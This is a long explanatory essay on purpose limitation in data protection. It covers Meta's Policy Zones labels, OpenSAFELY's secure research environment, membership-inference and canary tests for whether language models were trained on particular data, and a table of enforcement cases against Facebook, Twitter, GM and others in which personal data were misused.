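If messages_sent carries the MESSAGING_DATA label, the query can go ahead. The service issues a cryptographically signed token, which the program that guards the warehouse uses for a final check before granting access. That program used to receive the read and write requests separately, so it could not detect that data would flow from one table to the other.

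If messages_sent has no label, Policy Zones blocks the flow and shows the engineer an error message with possible repairs. The engineer can label the new table, which restricts its later use, or take the messaging data out of the job. The engineer can also have the flow reclassified, so that the label goes no further. The software sometimes adds a missing label itself if the engineer's intention is clear.

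### From the table to a spam filter

Suppose Meta's engineers use message_metadata to train a spam filter. They assign the model a "model type" that describes its business purpose. In Meta's example, the type is messaging_spam_filter, which carries the MESSAGING_DATA label.

When the training job reads the table, it takes on the table's label. Everything the job writes must carry that label, including temporary tables and the finished model. If engineers later load the stored model to train it further, the new job inherits the model's label. The system checks each job as a whole rather than each row it reads, which keeps the overhead low.

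If an advertising team tried to train on the same table, it would have to declare a purpose that MESSAGING_DATA does not allow, and the check would fail. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes a similar rule for data from people's conversations with its AI glasses. A training job that uses protected data starts only if every dataset in it is permitted for the job's purpose. But a label on the finished model covers the whole model and does not separate one customer's data from another's within the weights.

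Meta says that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of different queries. It also reports trillions of user consent checks an hour. On these figures, each query accounts for about a hundred flows a day on average, so any decision about a query, right or wrong, affects people's protection many times.

### Labels that spread too far

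The rule that every output inherits its sources' restrictions can restrict far too much. If a job adds up all the messages sent worldwide each day, the total reveals nothing about any one person, but it still inherits the MESSAGING_DATA label. The engineers who plan server capacity may then be unable to use it. If they combine it with a table of electricity costs, the label spreads to that result as well. A job that reads messaging data by accident also passes the label on. After enough steps, much of the warehouse could be off limits for no good reason, and staff would start to see the labels as a nuisance to get around.

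Meta addresses this with reclassification. Each label has its own rules for when it may stop spreading. Grounds for stopping include review by a human expert and privacy-protecting transformations such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any individual.

Meta first tried to avoid reclassification by writing more detailed rules about which flows were safe. These captured most of the subtleties, but engineers found it very hard to work out why the software had blocked a job. Meta switched to simple labels and left the difficult cases to reclassification. This was probably sensible, but it made some of the most important decisions exceptions to the flow rule. If an expert wrongly decides that a table no longer needs its label, everything made from that table loses the protection, and later checks won't reveal the mistake.

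Overrides carry a similar risk. Policy Zones normally derives a training job's labels from the data the job reads, but users can replace these labels by hand when they write the job or through its model type. They may do so for a good reason, such as correcting a label that spread by accident, or just to get the job to run.

Coverage is also incomplete. Some warehouse jobs run ordinary program code instead of SQL, and the software can't always trace which inputs affected which outputs. Meta has gone back to storing data separately for these jobs for now. It also still relies on the older checks in systems that don't use Policy Zones yet.

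### Whether the labels are right

All of this depends on labeling the data correctly. A column named "age" may hold a person's age or the length of time a computer should keep a temporary file. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) uses this example to explain how the company classifies data. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases. A language model handles the rest, which are new or ambiguous, using evidence such as the code that produced the column and the systems that use it. People review the examples Meta uses to test the system, and they must approve any new rule that could change how sensitive data is protected.

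If the system labels the temporary file's age as personal, it blocks harmless jobs. If it fails to label a person's age as personal, Policy Zones will let that data flow wherever its other labels allow.

Overall accuracy can be high despite these misses. If 1 column in 1,000 is sensitive, a classifier that labels every column harmless is 99.9% accurate but misses every sensitive one. Meta found a classifier with high overall accuracy that missed many examples of a rare sensitive category. In another case, a broad new rule let the system classify more data automatically but made it worse at finding one sensitive type. Meta caught this in a trial run and narrowed the rule. It does not publish the error rates of the classifiers it uses, so outsiders can't tell how many sensitive columns still lack a label.

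### What a passed check proves

Suppose an engineer at Meta wants to use message metadata for advertising and is willing to lie. With purpose-based access control, one false declaration might be enough. With Policy Zones, the engineer could claim to be training a spam filter, but the finished model would carry the MESSAGING_DATA label, and the engineer would have to lie again or persuade somebody to remove the label before using the model for advertising. Each further step gives colleagues another chance to notice and auditors another decision to question later. The system should therefore work fairly well against carelessness and reasonably well against one dishonest employee.

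These checks do much less to stop a company that has decided to misuse the data. Meta writes the central list of purposes that each label allows. If its managers added advertising to the list for MESSAGING_DATA, the advertising job would pass, and the tens of millions of daily checks would show only that the software was following the new list.

Academic designs have a similar limit. Wang, Khan and colleagues, in *PRIVGUARD*, built a program that examines an analyst's code before releasing the results. In their example, an analyst charting users' ages remembers to leave out children but forgets to add the random noise that the rules require, so the system keeps the chart encrypted until she submits code to add it. The program can check such conditions because they concern what the code does, but it can't check purpose, which the design leaves to a human auditor after the analysis. Wang and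 colleagues also assume that analysts are "honest but reckless", which is probably true of most analysts but excludes the cases that worry regulators most.

The evidence about Policy Zones comes from Meta, which has an interest in making the system look good. The company's figures measure how much the software checks, but not how much misuse it prevents. Meta can first run a new restriction in a "logging mode", which records violations without blocking them. It does not say how many restrictions are still in this mode, what share of its systems Policy Zones covers, or how often staff override a label.

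A data protection authority could ask for these numbers, the history of the central list, and a record of every reclassification and override. It could then trace some phone numbers or messages through the warehouse to check whether they had kept their labels. This would be much more manageable than examining millions of automatic decisions, because most opportunities to defeat the system involve the relatively few decisions made by people.

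### Sending the code to the data

Some medical researchers work under a stricter arrangement, in which they never receive the data. OpenSAFELY, for example, is software for studying the records English family doctors keep about their patients. A team at the University of Oxford leads its development, and NHS England, which runs the country's health service, is the data controller. The records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two companies that already store them. Research access to Optum's records closed in January 2026 pending an agreement on funding.

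A researcher first applies to NHS England to have a project approved. She writes her code using dummy data, which have the same structure as the real records but describe nobody. The code then runs on the real records inside the secure environment, where she can see only the resulting tables and graphs. Before any of these leave, at least two trained people check that they don't reveal information about individuals. According to OpenSAFELY's technical documentation, the checkers also check that the results are consistent with the project's approval.

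The public can see who ran code on the records and when. Researchers must also publish the code within 12 months of running it on real data. If a project had approval to compare asthma treatments but its code sorted patients by alcohol consumption, an outsider could notice and ask why. Nobody outside Meta can check a training job there in this way. NHS England also approves each project's purpose, whereas Meta sets its own.

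A researcher's code in OpenSAFELY shows what they calculated, but the same calculation may fit more than one purpose, just as the doctor's referral of an unclear X-ray fitted both treatment and profit. OpenSAFELY therefore goes slightly too far when it says that everyone can be confident that researchers have used the data only for the approved purpose. A drug company could also use a published table for marketing. But the table contains no individual records, so a hidden motive can do patients less harm than if the researcher had a copy of the data.

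Few commercial uses could work this way. The checkers deal with most requests in under seven days, which is quick for a medical study but too slow for a customer waiting for a login code. The shop also needs the actual phone number, not a table of averages. At Meta's scale, if two people each spent five minutes checking each of 10 million flows a day, the company would need more than 200,000 full-time checkers.

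The EU is extending a similar model to health data across its member states. The regulation that created the European Health Data Space came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data will apply from March 2029. A company or researcher that wants to analyse individual records will need a public body's permit, which will state the purpose. They will have to work in a secure environment that logs what they do, and may take away only non-personal results. The law allows purposes such as scientific research but bans others, including advertising and decisions to change people's insurance premiums. Inspectors will be able to compare the log with the purpose in the permit, which the public body will have set before the work began.

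Even when data do not leave a secure environment, people may disagree about whether a use is allowed. In a different secure environment, also run by NHS England, researchers trained an AI model named Foresight to predict what will happen next in a patient's medical history. They used records from about 57 million people, with details such as names removed. In June 2025, Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that doctors' leaders had not known about this use of family doctors' data, which had been collected for research on Covid-19. Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope", according to the RCGP (2025).

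NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* had described the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". Read broadly, that phrase covers almost any illness since 2020. The secure environment could keep the records from leaving, but people still had to decide whether permission for Covid research extended to training a general model of patients' health.

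The environment may still have limited the consequences. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, says that the project had broken the rules but that the team had not asked to take any results out before the pause. If that is right, NHS England could stop the project while it still controlled both the model and the records.

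## Testing from outside whether data were used

An outsider can't see a company's logs, but can sometimes run an experiment on the company. The outsider supplies a new piece of data through one channel only, then looks for its effects elsewhere. The investigator who gave each shop a different new phone number did this. The data must be new, so that nobody else could have supplied them, and the outsider must first check that the effect is absent. If advertisers could already reach someone through the number, the outsider would learn nothing about the shop by finding that they still can.

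### The phone numbers Facebook used for advertising

Venkatadri, Lucherini and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating sources of PII used in Facebook's targeted advertising*, ran this experiment on Facebook in early 2018. Facebook let advertisers upload lists of personally identifying information (PII), such as phone numbers and email addresses, and show advertisements to the users who matched. It estimated how many of the matched users used Facebook each day, without revealing who they were. If adding a phone number to a list raised the true count, advertisers could target somebody through that number.

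Facebook blurred the estimates, which made a single extra person hard to detect. The researchers uploaded lists of known numbers and worked out the method. Facebook rounded the true count to a multiple of two, shifted it by a random amount from a range of 20 values, then rounded the result to a multiple of ten. The shift depended on the list, so uploading the same list again gave the same estimate.

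The researchers got around this with fake Italian phone numbers that were too long to exist. Adding fake numbers left the audience unchanged but produced a new random shift. They combined a list with every pair from a set of 50 fakes, which gave 1,225 estimates for the same audience. They built the list so that its true count was on the edge of the next multiple of two, and one more real user would move the rounded count up by two. Since the shift covered 20 values, adding a real user should reduce the number of estimates at the lowest value by about 123, a tenth of the total. They treated a drop of more than 90 as a match. In a trial, the method correctly distinguished a set of fake phone numbers and email addresses from five real ones.

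They then bought SIM cards and discarded any number that advertisers could already target. They gave Facebook each remaining number in only one way and checked daily for a month whether advertisers could target it. They did the same with some email addresses. If a number became targetable, they aimed an ad at it and checked whether the ad appeared in the account they controlled.

| How Facebook got the number | When advertisers could target it | Test advertisement seen |
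|---|---|---|
| Added to the user's profile | Within 6 days | No |
| Given for two-factor authentication (login codes) | After 22 days | Yes |
| Given for alerts about unfamiliar logins | After 17 days | Yes |
| Given to Facebook Messenger | After 9 days | No |
| In another person's uploaded contacts | After 36 days at most | Yes |
| Given to WhatsApp | Not within a month | Not tried |
| In an advertiser's uploaded list (tested with an email address) | Not within a month | Not tried |

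Facebook used the two-factor number for advertising even though the researchers had set the account's privacy controls to their strictest options. Its mobile app did not mention other uses when a user added a security number. The website said that the number would help people "find friends, get SMS updates and more", and linked "and more" to its general data policy. EFF, a digital rights group, noted that until a few months earlier Facebook had required a phone number for every kind of two-factor authentication, including kinds that work without one.

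To test whether Facebook used uploaded contacts for advertising, the researchers saved a new number in a phone's address book next to a team member's name and email address, then let Messenger copy the address book. Advertisers could soon reach that person through the number, which the person had never given Facebook. The number did not appear on the person's profile or in the personal data Facebook let users download, so Facebook's disclosures to the person would not have revealed it.

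The positive results are strong evidence, because advertisers could not target any of these numbers beforehand. The missing advertisements only slightly weaken this evidence, since advertisers compete for space and even the successful campaigns delivered fewer than half of their advertisements. The negative results are weaker evidence, because Venkatadri and colleagues tried only one way of linking WhatsApp to a Facebook account, and Facebook might have used the number later or under other conditions. They also used only a few accounts, so we can't estimate from their study how often Facebook used security numbers for advertising.

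When the researchers reported their method, Facebook replied that revealing whether a number belonged to some account was "extremely low risk" and closed the report. It later removed the estimates of daily users, after the team showed that the estimates could leak users' personal attributes. The Jakarta Post's *Facebook admits phone numbers may be used to target ads* (2018) quotes the company's public defence that it used the information people provided to improve what it offered them. Facebook then told the campaign group Privacy International (2019) that it no longer used new numbers "added directly through the two-factor authentication flow" to match advertisers' lists or deliver advertisements. That answer did not cover the security numbers it already held. Regulators have since penalised both Facebook and Twitter over their use of security numbers.

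### Looking for training data in a model

AI companies offer no audience estimates for their training data, so an outsider has to look for traces of the data in the model itself. Training raises the probability that a language model assigns to the text it trains on. A membership inference test measures the probability the model assigns to a document and classifies the document as training data if that probability is high enough. But models also assign high probabilities to predictable documents they never trained on.

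Researchers often summarise a test's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued that average measures don't show whether a test can identify any document with confidence. It preferred to count how many training documents a test correctly flags while wrongly flagging no more than about 0.1% of outside documents. This measure is better for accusing a company of using particular documents, because a test can beat guessing on average and still be wrong about most of the documents it flags.

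Some early tests seemed to work well only because of how researchers had chosen the documents. The test set WikiMIA used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training documents and articles from 2023 onwards as documents the model could not have seen. Newer articles mention newer events, so software can separate the two groups without using the model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, easily beating the best membership test on the same articles. Removing duplicates from the two groups in different ways causes a similar problem, and word counts alone have separated the groups in some of these test sets with an AUC of up to 0.86.

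Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by testing models saved partway through training. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the documents used before and after the save come from the same mixture. None of six published tests did significantly better than guessing on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### The strongest tests

Better tests compare the model with others that did not train on the document, which helps to separate the effect of training from the document's own predictability. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models. Their test clearly beat guessing, but when models saw each document once, as is common in large training runs, its AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for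 a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. The test worked better with repetition, and its AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to an ideal experiment. They repeated a stage of 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer had published the data and their order. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to replace part of the original data. They could then compare their model with the developer's, which had trained on the same data apart from those replacements.

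The researchers ran their main analysis on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner. But when they set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. A refined version caught 8.8%. If 2 in every 1,000 suspected documents were in the training data, more than 99% of those that the basic test flagged would be false alarms.

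With a separate threshold for each type of document, the basic test caught 52% of posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition again helped. The test caught about 41% of papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though each figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Later training to follow instructions left 89% of the average effect in place, so a company can't count on such training to remove the evidence.

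Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. An outsider who had only the version of the model published before this stage would need 87 pairs. Chatbot users might therefore be able to prove as a group that a company had trained on their messages, even if none of them could prove it alone, but they would need similar messages that the company had certainly not used. Banaei and colleagues also show that the test can fail without a proper match. Training on some scientific papers raised the probability the model assigned to other papers too, so when they compared 13 papers they had never inserted with posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

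All these models are far smaller than today's leading commercial ones, and the results may not carry over.

### Why the error rate is usually unknown

Suppose a writer accuses a company of training on her articles because its model assigns them a high probability. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that the model would assign them such a high probability without having been trained on them. To measure it directly, somebody would have to retrain the model many times without her articles, which is far too expensive and requires data that only the company has. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership tests therefore can't provide convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on particular data.

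The writer could compare her articles with ones she wrote after the company had finished collecting data, but those would cover different events. She could instead compare them with unpublished drafts, but a model can learn details of the published versions from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the version with Harry Potter, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias.

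Tests also raise false alarms about documents that closely resemble training data but were not part of it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that this happens often, and they point out that an accused company could use it to discredit an auditor in court.

These objections mostly don't apply to the OLMo experiment because a coin toss decided which documents were included. An ordinary person can do something similar by making a random choice before handing over the data.

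### Randomly chosen canaries

Suppose a chatbot company promises not to train on private conversations, and a user doubts it. She generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and form, picks one at random and types it into a private chat. She keeps the other 999 secret. When the company releases its next model, she measures the probability the model assigns to each string and finds that the one she typed has the highest.

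If the company did not train on her chat, the model has no connection with her draw. It still ranks the 1,000 strings in some order, but only one can be first, and she was equally likely to have drawn any of them. The chance that she drew that one is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if there are N candidates and she counts any rank from 1 to k as a success, then:

false-positive rate ≤ k / N

A place in the top ten out of 1,000 would therefore happen by luck at most 1% of the time. She doesn't need to retrain the model or know anything about its other training data.

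The calculation holds only if the draw was random and the string reached the model by no other route. If she posted it on a public forum, or somebody quoted it, the company could have collected it there. She should also lodge the list and the result of the draw with someone trustworthy beforehand, or the company could say that she picked the winner afterwards. She must also report her failures, because someone who runs 100 such tests on innocent companies has about a 9.5% chance of at least one first place (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095).

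The chance that the company is innocent is also not 1 in 1,000. Suppose 5% of companies secretly train on private chats, and the canary ranks first at half of them. A first-place rank is then 500 times as likely at a guilty company as at an innocent one, so it lowers the chance that the company is innocent from 95% to about 4%.

A canary may rank first at far fewer than half of the companies that used the data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted made-up sentences in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Sentences repeated 100 times in a book were undetectable, while 100-token sentences repeated 1,000 times reached an AUC of about 0.75. The OLMo researchers detected papers after far fewer repeats, but they inserted whole documents and had an almost identical model for comparison. A user who types one string into one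 chat inserts much less text and has no such model.

Repeating text many times creates another problem, because developers often remove duplicates before training. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes changing a few tokens in each copy. With 4 of every 100 tokens replaced, the average AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.87, and deduplication became highly unlikely to remove the copies. Filters for low-quality text are harder to avoid. Meeus and colleagues found that models memorise improbable strings best, which are probably the strings filters are most likely to discard.

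Deduplication and filtering make it easier for a company that broke its promise to pass the test, so a canary that leaves no trace is weak evidence that the company kept it. They don't make a false accusation more likely, because they don't depend on which string the user drew. The user also needs the model's exact probabilities, which she can get only if the company releases the model or offers a suitable interface.

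Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. A publisher can watermark its text by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words, then check whether the model favours them too. Or an accuser can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which it would be very unlikely to do by chance. But most training data never comes out this way, so failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

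### Asking developers to prove what they used

The law could require developers to prove what they trained on, instead of leaving outsiders to search for traces. The EU already requires public summaries of training content, but these rely on the developer's word. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that a developer give an auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved throughout training. A model's memory of a document is usually strongest just after it trains on that document, so the auditor can check whether each saved copy matches the data the developer says came just before it.

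To prevent a developer from inventing a false history that leads to the same model, the order of the data and the model's starting point must come from a random number calculated from the dataset. Changing one document would then change the entire order. The new checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, plus the computing needed to repeat any suspicious stretch of training.

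This method is better at exposing false claims about declared data than at finding undeclared data, which the auditor doesn't know to look for. Large additions change the model by a suspicious amount, but Choi and colleagues admit that a modest addition to a few stretches of training would escape detection. A company that slipped a small batch of private messages into a large training run might well pass. The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data do not exist in advance. Developers now commonly use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training.

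Developers would also be reluctant to hand over their data and models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running the checks on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust. The inspector would see digital fingerprints of the files and the results of the checks, but not the files themselves.

Cryptography might remove the need for a trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its input data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the developer commits to a dataset, so that it can't change the data later, then proves that training on this dataset produced the model. An auditor can then ask questions about the data without seeing them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such proofs of training as still at the prototype stage.

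The main obstacle is how long the proofs take. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model. Even at that speed, proving the 23,852 steps of the OLMo stage would take more than eight months, and OLMo is a larger model.

Liang and colleagues therefore leave out the training and prove only how a finished model performs on text an auditor chooses. Their prototype needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Such a proof doesn't show what data the model trained on, but it could make canaries more useful. The company would commit to its model before learning which strings the auditor would test, then prove the probability the model assigns to each string while keeping the model secret. At one proof per string, testing 1,000 strings would take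 roughly 11 to 16 hours. The company could still submit one model for testing and use another, so the auditor would also need proof that the submitted model was the one serving customers.

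## The enforcement record and its remedies

A year after researchers revealed that Facebook was using phone numbers given for account security to target advertising, the FTC included the practice in its charges against the company. The table lists that case and nine others in which an organisation used personal data for a purpose other than the one people had supplied it for. Most of the companies settled, so no court tried the allegations against them.

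| Case | Stated purpose | Actual use | How it came to light | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (FTC, 2019) | Securing accounts with phone numbers | Targeting advertisements | University researchers and journalists | $5 billion for breaking an earlier order; ban on using these numbers for advertising |
| TraceTogether (Singapore, 2021) | Tracing contacts of people with Covid-19 | A police murder investigation | A minister's answer in parliament | None; a new law limited police use to serious crimes |
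| Everalbum (FTC, 2021) | Storing and organising photographs | Training facial recognition to sell to businesses | Journalists | No fine; deletion of photographs and models |
| Clearview AI (several countries, from 2021) | Sharing photographs online | A face-search service for police | Journalists | More than €90 million in EU fines, apparently unpaid |
| Twitter (FTC, 2022) | Securing accounts with phone numbers and email addresses | Targeting advertisements | The company's own announcement | $150 million; ban on using the data for advertising |
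| Amazon Alexa (FTC, 2023) | Answering children's spoken requests | Keeping recordings to improve speech recognition | Campaigners' complaint and journalists | $25 million; deletion of some recordings |
| Healthline (California, 2025) | Providing health articles | Sending article titles to advertising companies | The regulator's own tests | $1.55 million; ban on sharing titles that suggest a diagnosis |
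| US tax records (2025–26) | Collecting tax | Finding people for immigration enforcement | The government's court filings | Court orders blocking the sharing |
| OkCupid (FTC, 2026) | Online dating | Training another company's facial recognition | Journalists | No fine; ban on misleading users |
| General Motors (California, 2026) | Giving drivers directions and emergency help | Sale to data brokers that rate drivers for insurers | Journalists, after regulators had begun a wider inquiry | $12.75 million; deletion; five-year ban on such sales |

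### Security numbers used for advertising

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address with prompts such as "Safeguard your account". It used these details to send login codes and let people back into locked accounts. According to the FTC, Twitter also let advertisers match the details with their own customer data, or with data from brokers, to show ads to particular people. More than 140 million users had supplied a number or address for security.

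Twitter itself revealed in October 2019 that it had used phone numbers collected for two-factor authentication for advertising. Help Net Security's *Twitter 2FA phone numbers “inadvertently” used for advertising purposes* (2019) quotes the company's announcement, which called the use unintentional. The FTC did not have to disprove this, because a company can deceive people without meaning to. But the FTC could seek a fine only because Twitter was already under a 2011 order. That order had settled a case about poor security and barred the company from misrepresenting how it protected private information.

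Twitter had also claimed to follow the Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. The Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* explains that the Privacy Shield's rules banned uses incompatible with the purposes users had authorised. Because Twitter had promised to follow those rules, the American authorities could enforce something close to Europe's purpose limitation rule.

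The FTC used the case to warn other companies that a sentence buried in a privacy policy is unlikely to correct a misleading statement on the form.

Facebook paid far more, but its $5 billion penalty was for breaking a 2012 order, chiefly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. The FTC charged Facebook separately over the phone numbers, under the general ban on deception, so we can infer little from that penalty about the price of misusing a phone number. World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order* quotes the complaint, which covers numbers that Facebook requested between November 2015 and March 2018.

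Facebook stopped using these numbers for advertising in June 2019, according to Infopackets' *Facebook Stops Using Phone Numbers for Advertisements*. That was a month before the FTC announced its ban and more than a year after the researchers' tests. A ban on one use can leave others untouched. Facebook had also used the numbers to suggest friends, and it took longer to stop doing that.

### Driving data, health articles and dating photographs

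General Motors (GM) used driving data in roughly the way the online shop in the earlier example wanted to use purchase records. Its OnStar service gives drivers directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), from 2020 to 2024 GM sold the names, locations and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. The brokers wanted to develop driver ratings that insurers could use to set premiums.

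GM's privacy policy said it did not sell driving or location data, which made the deception easy to prove. GM also had an internal privacy programme that required it to tell customers which parties might receive their data, so an auditor who checked only for such rules would have found nothing wrong. In its first data minimisation case, California accused GM of keeping the data long after OnStar needed them.

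Drivers in other states may have paid more for insurance because of the sales, but California drivers apparently did not, because the state forbids insurers from using driving data to set premiums. This ban on a particular use protected them after purpose limitation had failed, which supports Bedoya and Vladeck's view that such bans are an indispensable backstop.

Healthline, a health information website, was easier to investigate because its readers' browsers sent the data to advertisers. In autumn 2023, California's investigators opted out of targeted advertising in three ways and found that the site still placed 118 advertising cookies, according to PPC Land's *Healthline settles largest CCPA violation case for $1.55 million* (2025). The site also sent advertising companies the titles of articles, including one for people newly diagnosed with HIV. One investigator read about Crohn's disease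 and then saw advertisements for Crohn's drugs. A data broker's file on him also included an entry for the disease, although neither fact proves that Healthline was the source.

WilmerHale's *California AG Issues Largest Monetary Penalty in Most Recent CCPA Enforcement Action* (2025) notes that the state charged Healthline with violating purpose limitation and the opt-out rules. Some of Healthline's contracts would have made it hard to control later uses of the data. One let an advertising company use the data for "any business purpose", which is even vaguer than the purposes the Article 29 Working Party rejected. Steptoe's *Four Takeaways for CCPA Covered Businesses from the Healthline Settlement* points out that Healthline did not admit wrongdoing. The company blamed a misconfigured opt-out and possibly a supplier's software.

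The dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photographs to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, in 2014. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that OkCupid placed no restrictions on how Clarifai could use the photographs, and that OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out the transfer. The New York Times exposed the transfer in 2019, but the FTC did not settle the case until March 2026. According to Global Dating Insights' *FTC settles with Match Group over OkCupid user data sharing*, the FTC said OkCupid and its parent company had concealed the sharing and impeded the investigation.

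Some recent European fines concern similar conduct. *13 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Ö Aktiengesellschaft* (Holzhofer, 2026) records a €13 million fine on an Austrian company for unlawfully processing people's party sympathies for marketing. Another entry in the same database, *1,20 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Openbank*, records a Spanish fine on a bank that sorted its customers' spending into categories without letting them object. Neither summary mentions purpose limitation, so a count of cases labelled that way would omit both.

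### When a government changes the purpose

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. Phones with the app exchanged coded signals with others nearby so that health officials could trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. Ministers said the data would be used only for this purpose. By January 2021, more than three-quarters of residents were using the app or a small token that did the same job. That month, a minister told parliament that the police could also demand the data under the ordinary law on criminal investigations. They had already done so in a murder case.

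The police had acted legally, because their general power to demand evidence overrode the government's promise. A month later, parliament limited their access to investigations of seven kinds of serious crime, including murder and terrorism. The new rule was clearer and narrower, but it gave the police a permanent exception that people had not known about when they joined.

American tax records have had stronger legal protection. Another agency may obtain a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, but its request must include the person's name and address. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive the information. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation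 over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289 to a single ICE employee.

Three lawsuits have followed:

- In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in February 2026 to block the agreement itself. It held that the law probably allows the IRS to disclose addresses if a request meets all the conditions.
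- In *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, a judge blocked the sharing procedure in November 2025, and the same appeals court upheld that order on 8 September 2026. The procedure did not make ICE supply an address for each person or limit the data to officials working on the case.
- In a Massachusetts case, a judge barred ICE and its parent department in February 2026 from viewing or using what they had already received. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that appeal judges seemed doubtful about the government's position at a hearing in October. They had apparently not ruled by early December.

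The two appeals rulings are consistent because one judged the agreement as written and the other judged what the agencies did. The IRS weakened its own case in February 2026 by admitting that it had answered some requests in which the address was incomplete or read "Unknown Address". It estimated that this affected less than 5% of the addresses it disclosed. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes the court's warning that officials who wilfully and illegally disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences".

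ICE could use an address to prosecute a crime, which the law allows, or just to find somebody to deport. The judges in Washington could check whether the requests contained an address and who received the answers, without having to establish which use ICE intended. Such conditions make bulk requests for a hidden purpose difficult, because each request needs an official and a real case. The Massachusetts order will be harder to enforce, because if ICE arrests somebody at home, it may have found the address in the tax data or in one of its many other sources.

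### How investigators learned of the violations

Journalists exposed four of the ten uses in the table, and researchers exposed Facebook's with help from journalists. Campaign groups complained to the FTC in 2019 about Amazon's speaker for children, and reporters found that year that Amazon kept transcripts after users deleted recordings. Twitter revealed its own conduct, as did Singapore's government when answering a question in parliament and the US government when defending lawsuits. A regulator's own tests uncovered only Healthline's violation, and no audit uncovered any of the ten.

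These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so a different list might give different shares. Audits did expose improper FBI searches and Europol's unsorted files. Regulators also find violations through sweeps, in which they check many companies at once. The California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) traces the state's settlements with Sephora and Sling TV to sweeps, but both cases were about opt-outs, which an investigator can test from outside the company.

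California is now trying the same approach on individualized pricing, which is harder to detect. In January 2026 it wrote to large retailers, grocers and hotels to ask whether they use customers' shopping history, location or other data to set individual prices. It based the inquiry on purpose limitation. Customers rarely know what anyone else paid, so asking the companies may be the only practical way to start. A company could lie in its reply, but it would be lying to an investigator.

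The table omits undiscovered cases, which probably differ from the ones in it. In eight of the ten listed cases, the data reached another organisation or was used to give outsiders a service they could observe, such as targeted advertising. Only Amazon and Everalbum kept both the data and its misuse largely internal.

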